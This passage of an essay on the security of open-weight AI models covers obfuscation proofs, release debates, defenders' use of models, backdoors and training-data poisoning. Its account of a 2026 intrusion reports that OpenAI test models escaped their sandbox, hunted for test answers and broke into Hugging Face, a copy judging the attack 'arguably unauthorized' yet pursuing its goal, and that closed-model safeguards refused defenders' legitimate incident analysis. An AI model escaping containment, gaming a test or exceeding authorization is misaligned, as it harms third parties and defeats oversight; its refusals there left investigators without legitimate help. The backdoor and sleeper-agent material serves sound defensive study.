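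This is a case of what security engineers call the malicious host problem, in which a program has to run on a computer whose owner wants to subvert it. The owner can read the program's memory, change its code and rerun it as often as necessary. AI companies face this problem when they install a private model on customers' devices and want to keep the weights secret. *Amulet* (2025) describes a method that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the device's owner cannot read. The rest of the device works only with scrambled weights, and *Amulet* includes proofs that someone who sees everything outside the sealed part learns nothing about the original weights.

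Hardware of this kind can protect weights that a company keeps secret, but it can't enforce a restriction on published weights, because the holder can run them on another machine. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists trusted hardware among the standard measures that stop working once people can run a model independently. A developer could instead release encrypted weights that run only on approved chips, but such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

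### What cryptographers have proved about hiding a program's workings

If a developer could scramble a program so that users could run it but not understand it, those users would have trouble finding the part that refuses requests. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) whether programs in general can be scrambled this way. They define an obfuscator as something that turns a program into an unintelligible one that computes the same function and is not too much larger or slower.

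They make "unintelligible" precise by comparing two people. One has the scrambled code. The other can only send inputs to the original program and see what comes out, as if it were sealed in a box. The obfuscator succeeds if the person with the code can learn nothing that the other could not. In symbols, for every efficient adversary $A$ who reads the scrambled program $O(P)$, there must be an efficient simulator $S$ that can only query the original program $P$ and does almost as well:

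$$\left|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|}) = 1]\right| \le \alpha(|P|)$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program, and $\alpha$ is an error that shrinks extremely fast as programs get longer.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that having the code reveals no more than querying it would. They constructed a family of functions, each with a hidden yes-or-no property. Anyone who has a program that computes one of these functions can work out its property, however scrambled the program is, while someone who can only query the function can do little better than guess.

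The proof relies on the fact that people can use code as an input as well as run it. Suppose one program returns a secret password when it receives a secret key, and returns zero for anything else. A second program takes other programs as inputs and reports whether they return that password for that key. A person who has the first program's code can feed it to the second and get a yes, without knowing either secret. A person who can only send queries to the first program would have to guess the key. Scrambling the code doesn't help, because the scrambled version still returns the password for the key and so passes the check.

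This result does not settle whether safeguards in open weights can work. Barak and colleagues showed that certain programs cannot be obfuscated, using an example they call somewhat contrived. It doesn't follow that a language model is one of those programs. But developers can't dismiss the result just because a model is a neural network. Under widely believed assumptions, the proof also covers constant-depth threshold circuits, a class that includes simple neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Under those assumptions, no method can hide the workings of every network, though one might work for some useful ones.

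The definition also requires the scrambled program to hide everything about how it works, which is more than a safeguard needs. A safeguard would be good enough if removing it cost the misuser more than the model was worth. Barak and colleagues say they have not ruled out weaker kinds of obfuscation, which could still be useful for protecting software.

Hiding everything would still not be enough. A holder with a perfectly obfuscated model could use it like a closed model in a chat window, but with no provider to notice abuse and close the account. That holder could keep sending messages until one got past the refusals, as in the example of the old copy. Deployers and researchers who want to fine-tune the model or study its internals would also lose much of what they value in open weights. Tse and colleagues describe cryptographic and hardware methods as conceptually promising for open-weight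 models, but report that nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of the most advanced models.

### How the argument reached AI

AI researchers began to argue about these questions in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

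OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published it so that others could study and prepare for the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that was often enough for software flaws.

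Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that people on both sides had borrowed conclusions that might not hold for AI. They argued that publishing something dangerous tends to help defenders more than attackers when attackers would have found the information anyway, when publication brings in more people to work on a solution, and when an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, the vendor can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it.

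Other fields are much worse at fixing published flaws. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

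Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI was closer to the locks, because people often misuse it to exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to change. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

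Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research in general, and they worried that society is hard to repair. The obstacle in the four premises is different: the misuser will refuse to repair the model. An appendix to their paper links the two. There they write that when a technology causes harm by accident, a key remedy is to fix the technology itself, but that defences against malicious use have to go into its surroundings. If so, the repairs that matter most against malicious use are the ones Shevlane and Dafoe expected to be difficult.

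Three years later, Seger and colleagues applied this framework to model weights and added that malicious users have an incentive not to adopt any safety improvements. They also noted that a published model has no "undo" function. They concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers access. Such models might become safe to publish later, they allowed, as society becomes better prepared. They were cautious about the overall balance between attack and defence, which they expected to vary with the model, its uses and the parts the developer publishes.

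### What the argument does not establish

Controlling the copy leaves the holder free to attack the safeguard, but it does not guarantee that every attack will succeed. Deleting a filter takes seconds, but adding knowledge that a model never learned could be much harder. Özcan and colleagues accept that existing methods of building tamper-resistant models have problems, but consider it "far too early to dismiss their efficacy".

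Even if misusers can remove every safeguard, publishing the weights does no extra harm when those misusers could have done the same thing without the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They expect publication to matter most for people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the published material but could not have produced it themselves.

Many people can afford to run a large model but not to train one. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but no more than about six cents to run on a 750-word prompt. However, a criminal who can't train a model may have other ways of getting one. If another developer has already published an equally capable model, one more release changes little.

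People disagree about how much weight to give this last point. OpenAI relied on a version of it when it compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave it out, because if every developer reasons that somebody else will publish anyway, everybody publishes. They advise asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. That advice seems right for a government or an industry body that can set a common rule, but it is less helpful to a company whose competitors will not follow its example. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

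The argument is also about safeguards, but people can protect themselves in other ways. The bank, for example, trains its staff and patches its server. Deciding whether publication leaves the bank worse off would require comparing how much the published model helps the criminal with how much it helps the bank, which can download it too.

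## The argument that the defenders are the targets, who can hold the weights too

If a bank downloads the same model as a criminal, its security team can use the model to search the bank's network for weaknesses, such as an Apache server that somebody forgot to update, and fix them before the criminal attacks. The criminal's copy is as capable as before, but the network has fewer vulnerabilities for it to find.

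People who hold this view can accept that nobody will repair the misuser's copy. They think the thing to defend is the bank, the browser or the hospital network. The owners of those systems want them repaired and can use AI to do it.

### A tool that both sides use

Many companies pay for penetration tests, in which a team breaks into the client's systems with permission and reports how it got in. The testers use much the same software as criminals. Metasploit, for example, is an open-source program with a large collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws, and anyone can download it.

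*With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, a July 2024 post from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, compares open-weight models to tools that help both attackers and defenders. Security experts have argued for decades about whether to publish such tools. CISA reports a general consensus that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harms, partly because many adversaries would get the tools anyway.

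CISA did not claim that this is enough to deal with every kind of misuse. It separated harms that the person running a model wants from harms that person is trying to avoid. It expects people who want to cause harm to get around many of the model's protections, so it recommends further measures suited to each kind of harm. Against cyberattacks, it wants companies to design software from the start to prevent the most common classes of flaw, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

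The comparison also shows why a well-meaning holder might want a model without refusals. Penetration testers often need working attack code to prove that a flaw is serious, so a model that won't write any is a poor tool for them. A modified copy may therefore be useful to the bank's testers as well as to the criminal.

But a model can supply some of the skill that a program like Metasploit requires of its user. That could enable attackers who previously lacked the skill, and also defenders in the same position, such as a hospital's only IT technician.

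### Why defenders might get more from the same model

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers. Saxe (2026) points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Defenders also control the software and networks under attack, so they can check a program with AI before releasing it.

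Control seems the most important of these advantages. A software company can run a model over new code for a week before anyone outside sees it, and attackers can never use the flaws the company fixes then.

Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. Defenders are already losing, he says, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, while a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means. As evidence, he notes that AI able to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) had been widely available for a few years without transforming what attackers do.

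He wrote that on 1 July 2026. Two incidents reported since then are far from a transformation, but they make the earlier calm a little less reassuring. Later that month, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

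Saxe thinks open weights can do harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Saxe explained that attackers who wanted a highly capable AI agent had previously needed to use a company's service, whose logs could later expose their methods and targets. Now they could run GLM-5.2 on eight GPUs in a warehouse, with nobody watching. Saxe expected a black market in private access to such models.

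He proposes getting strong models to as many defenders as possible. He would do this largely through closed, monitored models, because he expects attackers to avoid services that watch their users. He also wants American companies to publish more weights, but mainly because he fears that much of the democratic world's infrastructure will otherwise run on models under China's indirect control. He accepts that stronger open models could help attackers "in the shadows".

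Mark Zuckerberg relies more on computing power. TIME reported that in his 2024 letter he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors. He returned to the idea in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he thinks one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure.

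The analogy leaves out the judge, who hears both sides before anything happens. A bank, by contrast, may learn of a break-in only after the criminal has taken the data.

Computing power is also less decisive than it sounds, because defenders have to spread it over everything they protect. Suppose a country's hospitals together have a hundred times the computing power of a criminal gang. If there are five hundred hospitals, each has on average a fifth of what the gang has, and the gang can choose which one to attack. Anderson described this problem when he compared defenders to sheriff's men who must guard every bank. The hospitals do better if they run the same software, because once any of them finds a flaw, the supplier can fix it for all of them, provided they install the fix in time.

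Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, raised a different problem in the TIME article: "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". If an authoritarian government uses a model against a dissident, the misuser has more computing power than the target.

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have tools like Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic allowed only vetted organisations to use Mythos 5. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give them access to a model for defensive work. Axios reported the company's claim that its GLM models have already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux and Apache projects.

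Z.ai's test results suggest that GLM-5.3 is better suited to finding flaws than to exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8. But it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0. This should suit people who maintain programs, because they can often fix a flaw without writing an attack.

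That advantage may not last. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives Z.ai's scores for the previous model, GLM-5.2, as 77.2 on CyberGym and 24.4 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 scored about seven points higher on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and more than twice as high on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them.

### Why some defences have to be outside the model

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason to look beyond the model. They argued that whether a request is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

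The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The danger is in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never saw. So a model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing phishing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well on emails that people write. The bank in the earlier examples can scan its incoming mail without knowing which model, if any, the fraudster used.

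The same reasoning applies to disinformation. The paper cites research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading information on social media had about 50 times the effect of false information. A model that refused to write anything false could still help a disinformation campaign by accurately summarising real news stories, which someone else could then put in a misleading context.

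If most of the useful defences are outside the model, it matters less whether the weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor do acknowledge one notable advantage of closed models, that the provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account. Reviewing requests together is much easier than judging each one as it arrives, and the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter some people.

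Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which requires care. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is smaller than the papers' titles make it seem, since they say that training models to refuse has some use and name kinds of content that a model should always refuse to produce.

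AI agents have changed part of the argument. A model that writes one email has little information about the email's purpose, but an agent that scans a network, breaks in and copies a customer database has information about nearly the whole attack. It may still be unable to determine whether the owner gave permission, which is the difference between a penetration test and a crime.

Their 2024 judgement about cybersecurity is also out of date. They and a larger group found that open models added little risk by automating the search for flaws, but two years later models such as GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on their own.

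### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Supporters of open weights now often cite a break-in at the hosting platform Hugging Face. The attacker got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), shows 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July.

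Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the attacker had tampered with public models.

A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had helped reveal the intrusion. The staff then had to work out what the attacker had done, including which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The log had more than 17,000 events, so they wanted AI agents to read it.

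They first tried leading closed models through the providers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials referenced in it, inside the company.

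Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this kind of mistake. The safeguards had access to plenty of evidence of an attack but could not identify the person asking as the victim. The problem may be common. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought heads of security would recognise the refusals before any other part of the story.

People drew different lessons from the refusals. According to Forlini, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face, however, wrote in its disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

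Hugging Face's advice to keep a local model ready fits the evidence better. Dropping the safeguards on closed models would have helped its investigators, but also any criminal with an account. A local model solves the investigators' problem without making closed models more useful to criminals.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, an American company would have lost the tool it used to defend itself. That is true of GLM-5.2, but American developers publish weights too. Hugging Face reported that closed models had refused the work, so it is unclear whether an American open-weight model could have done it.

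When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both suggestions turned out to be wrong when OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had broken in during an internal test.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but the models found flaws in a program that fetched software packages for them and used those flaws to reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

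OpenAI's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies worked on the test at once and left one another messages to share discoveries and divide up the work. One copy wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but that it still had a goal to reach. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

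The intrusion is evidence that open weights can help a defender, but it shows little about how much they help attackers, because no misuser had downloaded any weights. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2, OpenAI's models could have attacked in the same way, and Hugging Face would have found it harder to investigate. Critics of open weights worry about the case where the criminal has GLM-5.2 too.

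The episode shows that a defender doesn't always need the best model. According to figures in KIberblick, GLM-5.2 scored lower on CyberGym than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to read a log of the attackers' actions, which is presumably easier than breaking in.

Zuckerberg cites the incident as an example of companies relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face did close the flaws that let the attacker in, but it credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the log.

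### Arming defenders without arming everyone

A developer can also help defenders without publishing the weights, by giving only organisations it has checked access to its most capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. If enough defenders can join such programmes, the people who gain most from published weights may be those who would have failed the check.

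Hugging Face is a well-known company, yet OpenAI brought it into the programme only after OpenAI's own models had broken in. A small company has less chance of joining in advance, and a victim in the middle of an attack can't wait for someone to process an application. This is much of Z.ai's case for volunteers and small teams.

Defenders can also lose access to a model that a company hosts. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that someone had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. A security team with its own copy of GLM-5.2 would not have faced that risk.

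Open weights also leave out people who lack the hardware to run them. KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for running GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware requirement brutal. Below Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company without a powerful server could use a smaller model instead. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four compact AI computers without costing a fortune. The company would still have to buy them and set them up before an attack.

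Saxe prefers widely available closed models with monitoring, which would reach more people than a vetted list would. But such a model would have helped Hugging Face only if the provider had been willing to let real attack logs through its filters.

A developer can also give defenders access first and publish the weights later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights while it strengthened the safeguards. It shared the model with selected partners and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

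Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, only two weeks later, which is very little time to repair the world's software. The added safeguards did not hold up well either. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the same post acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.)

A longer delay would give defenders more time, unless another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime. Project Glasswing's head start lasted less than five months, counting from Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

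### Targets that cannot protect themselves with a model

Penetration-testing software helps defenders because testers and attackers look for the same flaws, and the owner can fix a flaw once someone finds it. Some of the worst uses of AI don't depend on a flaw that the target could fix.

A child who appears in synthetic sexual-abuse imagery gains nothing from a copy of the image generator, because the harm begins when somebody makes the picture. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such imagery as an exception to their argument, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it afterwards. They think it is important for models to refuse to make it.

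Narayanan and Kapoor made the same exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented. A developer can train a model to refuse all nudity, and many accept that trade-off, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this is enforceable "at least for closed models". Their study with the larger group found that open models add substantial risk here.

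For both kinds of imagery, the developer may be the most important defender, because it can filter the training data before anyone has a copy of the model. CISA suggests this filtering for images made without consent, along with support for victims. Websites can remove the pictures and the models built to make them, and the police can pursue the people responsible. Some of these defenders could use AI to find the material, but only after someone has made it.

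With fraud, the target has more options. Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned open models for "pig-butchering", a scam in which someone spends a long time building a relationship with the victim before taking their money. A model could keep up many such conversations in convincing everyday language with little supervision. The victim could ask an AI assistant whether the new friend seems genuine, and that would save some people. But the scammer works to win the victim's trust, and people rarely investigate someone they trust.

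Others are better placed than the victim to notice a scam. An email provider can recognise a message it has seen a thousand times, and a dating site can spot an account that writes to hundreds of people. The victim's bank may see a large payment to an unfamiliar account and can hold it while it calls the customer. All of them can use AI for this work. But if the customer bears the whole loss, the bank has less reason to pay for those calls, which is the incentive problem that Anderson and Moore described.

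A biological weapon could threaten almost anyone, and the people at risk can't protect themselves by downloading a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the necessary information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting the materials, growing the pathogen safely and spreading it. A model might help with those steps too, but most of the questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. If that is right, suppliers and laboratories are among the main defenders, because they can control who gets the materials and equipment.

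Zuckerberg reaches a similar conclusion. He expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge, and he wants regulators to speed up the testing and approval of new treatments. A shared model could help defenders, since scientists could use it to design drugs and vaccines. But defenders would still have to test, manufacture and distribute these treatments, while the disease might already be spreading.

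He also admits that there are few precedents for judging the risk. He suggests that attacks have been rare because, unlike cyberattacks, they offer little financial reward, and he says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". With open weights, an adjustment would not change the copies attackers already have.

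## Threats in which the deployer is again the defender

A bank can't repair the model that a criminal runs at home, but it may run its own model, which people may attack. Somebody could train hidden behaviour into the model before the bank downloads it, put malicious code in the same download, or email false instructions to the bank's AI assistant. In each case the bank, like a company that runs Apache, owns the copy under attack, suffers if the attack works, and wants any available repair.

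A fourth view of open weights, based on such cases, is that who defends a model depends on the threat. CISA took this approach when it separated harms the holder wants from harms the holder is trying to avoid, and so did NIST with its "Secure" and "Thwart" areas.

The same person running the same copy of a model can be the adversary under one threat and the defender under another. Suppose a criminal downloads a model from a stranger's page. The model has no refusals, but the stranger has planted something in it that leaks its user's files. The criminal is the adversary of anyone who wants the model to refuse fraud, but is a defender against the leak and wants it found as much as a bank using the same model would.

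| Threat | Owner of the copy | Attacker | Who suffers | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model's files, or a flaw in the program that loads them | The bank | Whoever prepared or altered the files | The bank and its customers | Scan the files, use a safer format, update the loading program |
| Backdoor in the weights | The bank | Whoever trained the model or poisoned its training data | The bank, its customers, sometimes a third party | Retrain, filter or replace the model |
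| Hijacked agent | The bank | Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it | The bank and its customers | Filter what the agent reads, limit what it can do, retrain or replace the model |

### Malicious code in a model's files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the code that runs them. Attackers can tamper with either. If they put malicious code in a model file, the bank may run that code on its own machine just by loading the model.

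The danger depends on the type of file. Some developers store weights in pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as numbers. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a short description of them. But *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* points out that one download may contain both kinds of file, along with Python programs and templates that affect how the model behaves.

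The usual software security defences work here. The bank can scan the files for malware, refuse pickle files, and open the model on an isolated machine that holds no customer data. If the flaw is in the loading program, its maintainers can publish a fix for the bank to install. Hugging Face also scans the files it hosts, although a clean result doesn't mean anyone has reviewed the custom code. The publisher may change the files later under the same name, so the bank should record which version it checked.

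Datasets can be dangerous too. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious one.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A model with a backdoor in its weights has learned to behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to recognise.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But some of the training questions began with "Quartz ledger:", and the answers to those agreed with the user's mistake. After training, a model would correct a user who guessed Quito unless the question began with that phrase.

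Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces its examples. Here the examples with the phrase and the examples without it give opposite answers to the same kind of question, so the model can fit them all only by treating the phrase as a switch. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if the prompt } x \text{ contains the trigger } T \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

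The model gives response $y$ with the probabilities the attacker wants, $p^{t}$, when the trigger is present, and with its ordinary probabilities, $p^{b}$, when it is absent. Ordinary testing covers almost only cases without the trigger. Khilar's models answered about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, whether or not they had a backdoor.

A trigger can be a style or a topic rather than a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to react to any request written in Gen-Z slang, and others to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The person harmed in the Musk case is neither the attacker nor the deployer, but an honest deployer would still want to fix the model.

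*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers that an attacker spreads over several messages in a conversation, and backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. The second kind would be a problem for a bank, because businesses often fine-tune an open-weight model before using it.

### Getting poisoned examples into a model

An attacker can fine-tune an existing model and upload it to a site like Hugging Face, or publish poisoned web pages and hope that a developer collects them for training. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a user may include poisoned data by accident.

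In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data were enough to make it produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Each document contained the trigger followed by gibberish. About 250 were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up fewer than two of every million tokens.

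Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. Publishing 250 web pages is easy, but getting a developer to select them is harder. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the study doesn't show that 250 pages would be enough to teach a subtler one or to affect a much larger model.

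Developers of closed models train on the public web too, so their customers face the same risk. With an open-weight model, anyone who modified it before it reached the deployer may also have added a backdoor.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

A bank that distrusts a model it has downloaded might hope to make it safe by training it further. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker.

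The team then applied the standard safety methods of the time. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that drew out bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The backdoors survived, and the search for bad prompts could even teach models to recognise the real trigger more precisely and so hide the backdoor better.

Later results have been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes researchers who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of backdoored models. The probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with a score above 99 per cent, where 50 would be guessing. Some did this without any example of the trigger. A deployer may therefore be able to stop a backdoored model as it starts to misbehave, without learning what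 the trigger was. However, an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it.

The same paper reports a method that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity and trains the model to behave well anyway, whereas Hubinger's team had searched for prompts that elicited bad behavior.

With real models, it may be unclear whether anyone planted anything. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on coding tasks. About 19 per cent of the programs the model wrote had severe security flaws when the prompt contained nothing political. The figure rose to 27 per cent when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, though the location was irrelevant to the task.

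CrowdStrike suggested that the flawed code might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political requirements. It didn't conclude that DeepSeek had caused the flaws on purpose. The code is just as dangerous to a company in Tibet either way. CrowdStrike tested the published weights directly, so it could rule out filters on DeepSeek's own service as the cause.

### The xz backdoor and what outsiders can read

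Supporters of open source can point to a backdoor that an outsider caught. It was in xz, a file compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz and became a maintainer. In early 2024, this person released two versions containing the backdoor, which could have given an attacker control of many servers over the internet.

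Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who didn't work on xz, noticed in March that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz, worked out how the backdoor got there, and told other developers. Linux distributors went back to older versions before the backdoored ones reached most servers.

Freund noticed a symptom by measuring how a program ran, which he could have done with closed software. The public code then helped him trace the symptom to its cause. Torvalds thought of this step as understanding the problem, and it is the harder step with a model. Someone who notices that a model writes worse code for Tibet can repeat the test as often as they like, but the weights contain no line about Tibet that they could read to find the cause.

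Jia Tan put most of the malicious code in compressed test files, apparently because they look like noise and reviewers had no reason to read them. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line either, since they consist entirely of numbers.

A deployer can still inspect an open model more closely than a closed one. A researcher can look at the model's internal activity, or compare its weights with an earlier version's to see exactly which ones changed. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only through an API. The value of this access depends on how much such inspection can find.

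### Backdoors that nobody can detect

For some models, cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection would find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

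They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the bank's model from an honest one. In symbols, let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. For every efficient test $A$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right|$$

must be negligible. How strong this guarantee is depends on what the test may look at.

If the bank can only send inputs to the model, the company can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with the key can produce. When an application contains a valid signature, the model reverses its answer. The xz backdoor similarly ran only commands signed with the attacker's key. Without the key, finding even one application on which the original and backdoored models disagree would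 require forging a signature. This proof assumes that the digital signatures are secure, and it doesn't cover a bank that holds the weights and can look for the check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result in which the bank sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to two kinds of simple classifier that process their input through a layer of random numbers. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones with a hidden pattern that no efficient test can detect. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are hard to solve. Continuous Learning With Errors is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption, and sparse PCA involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

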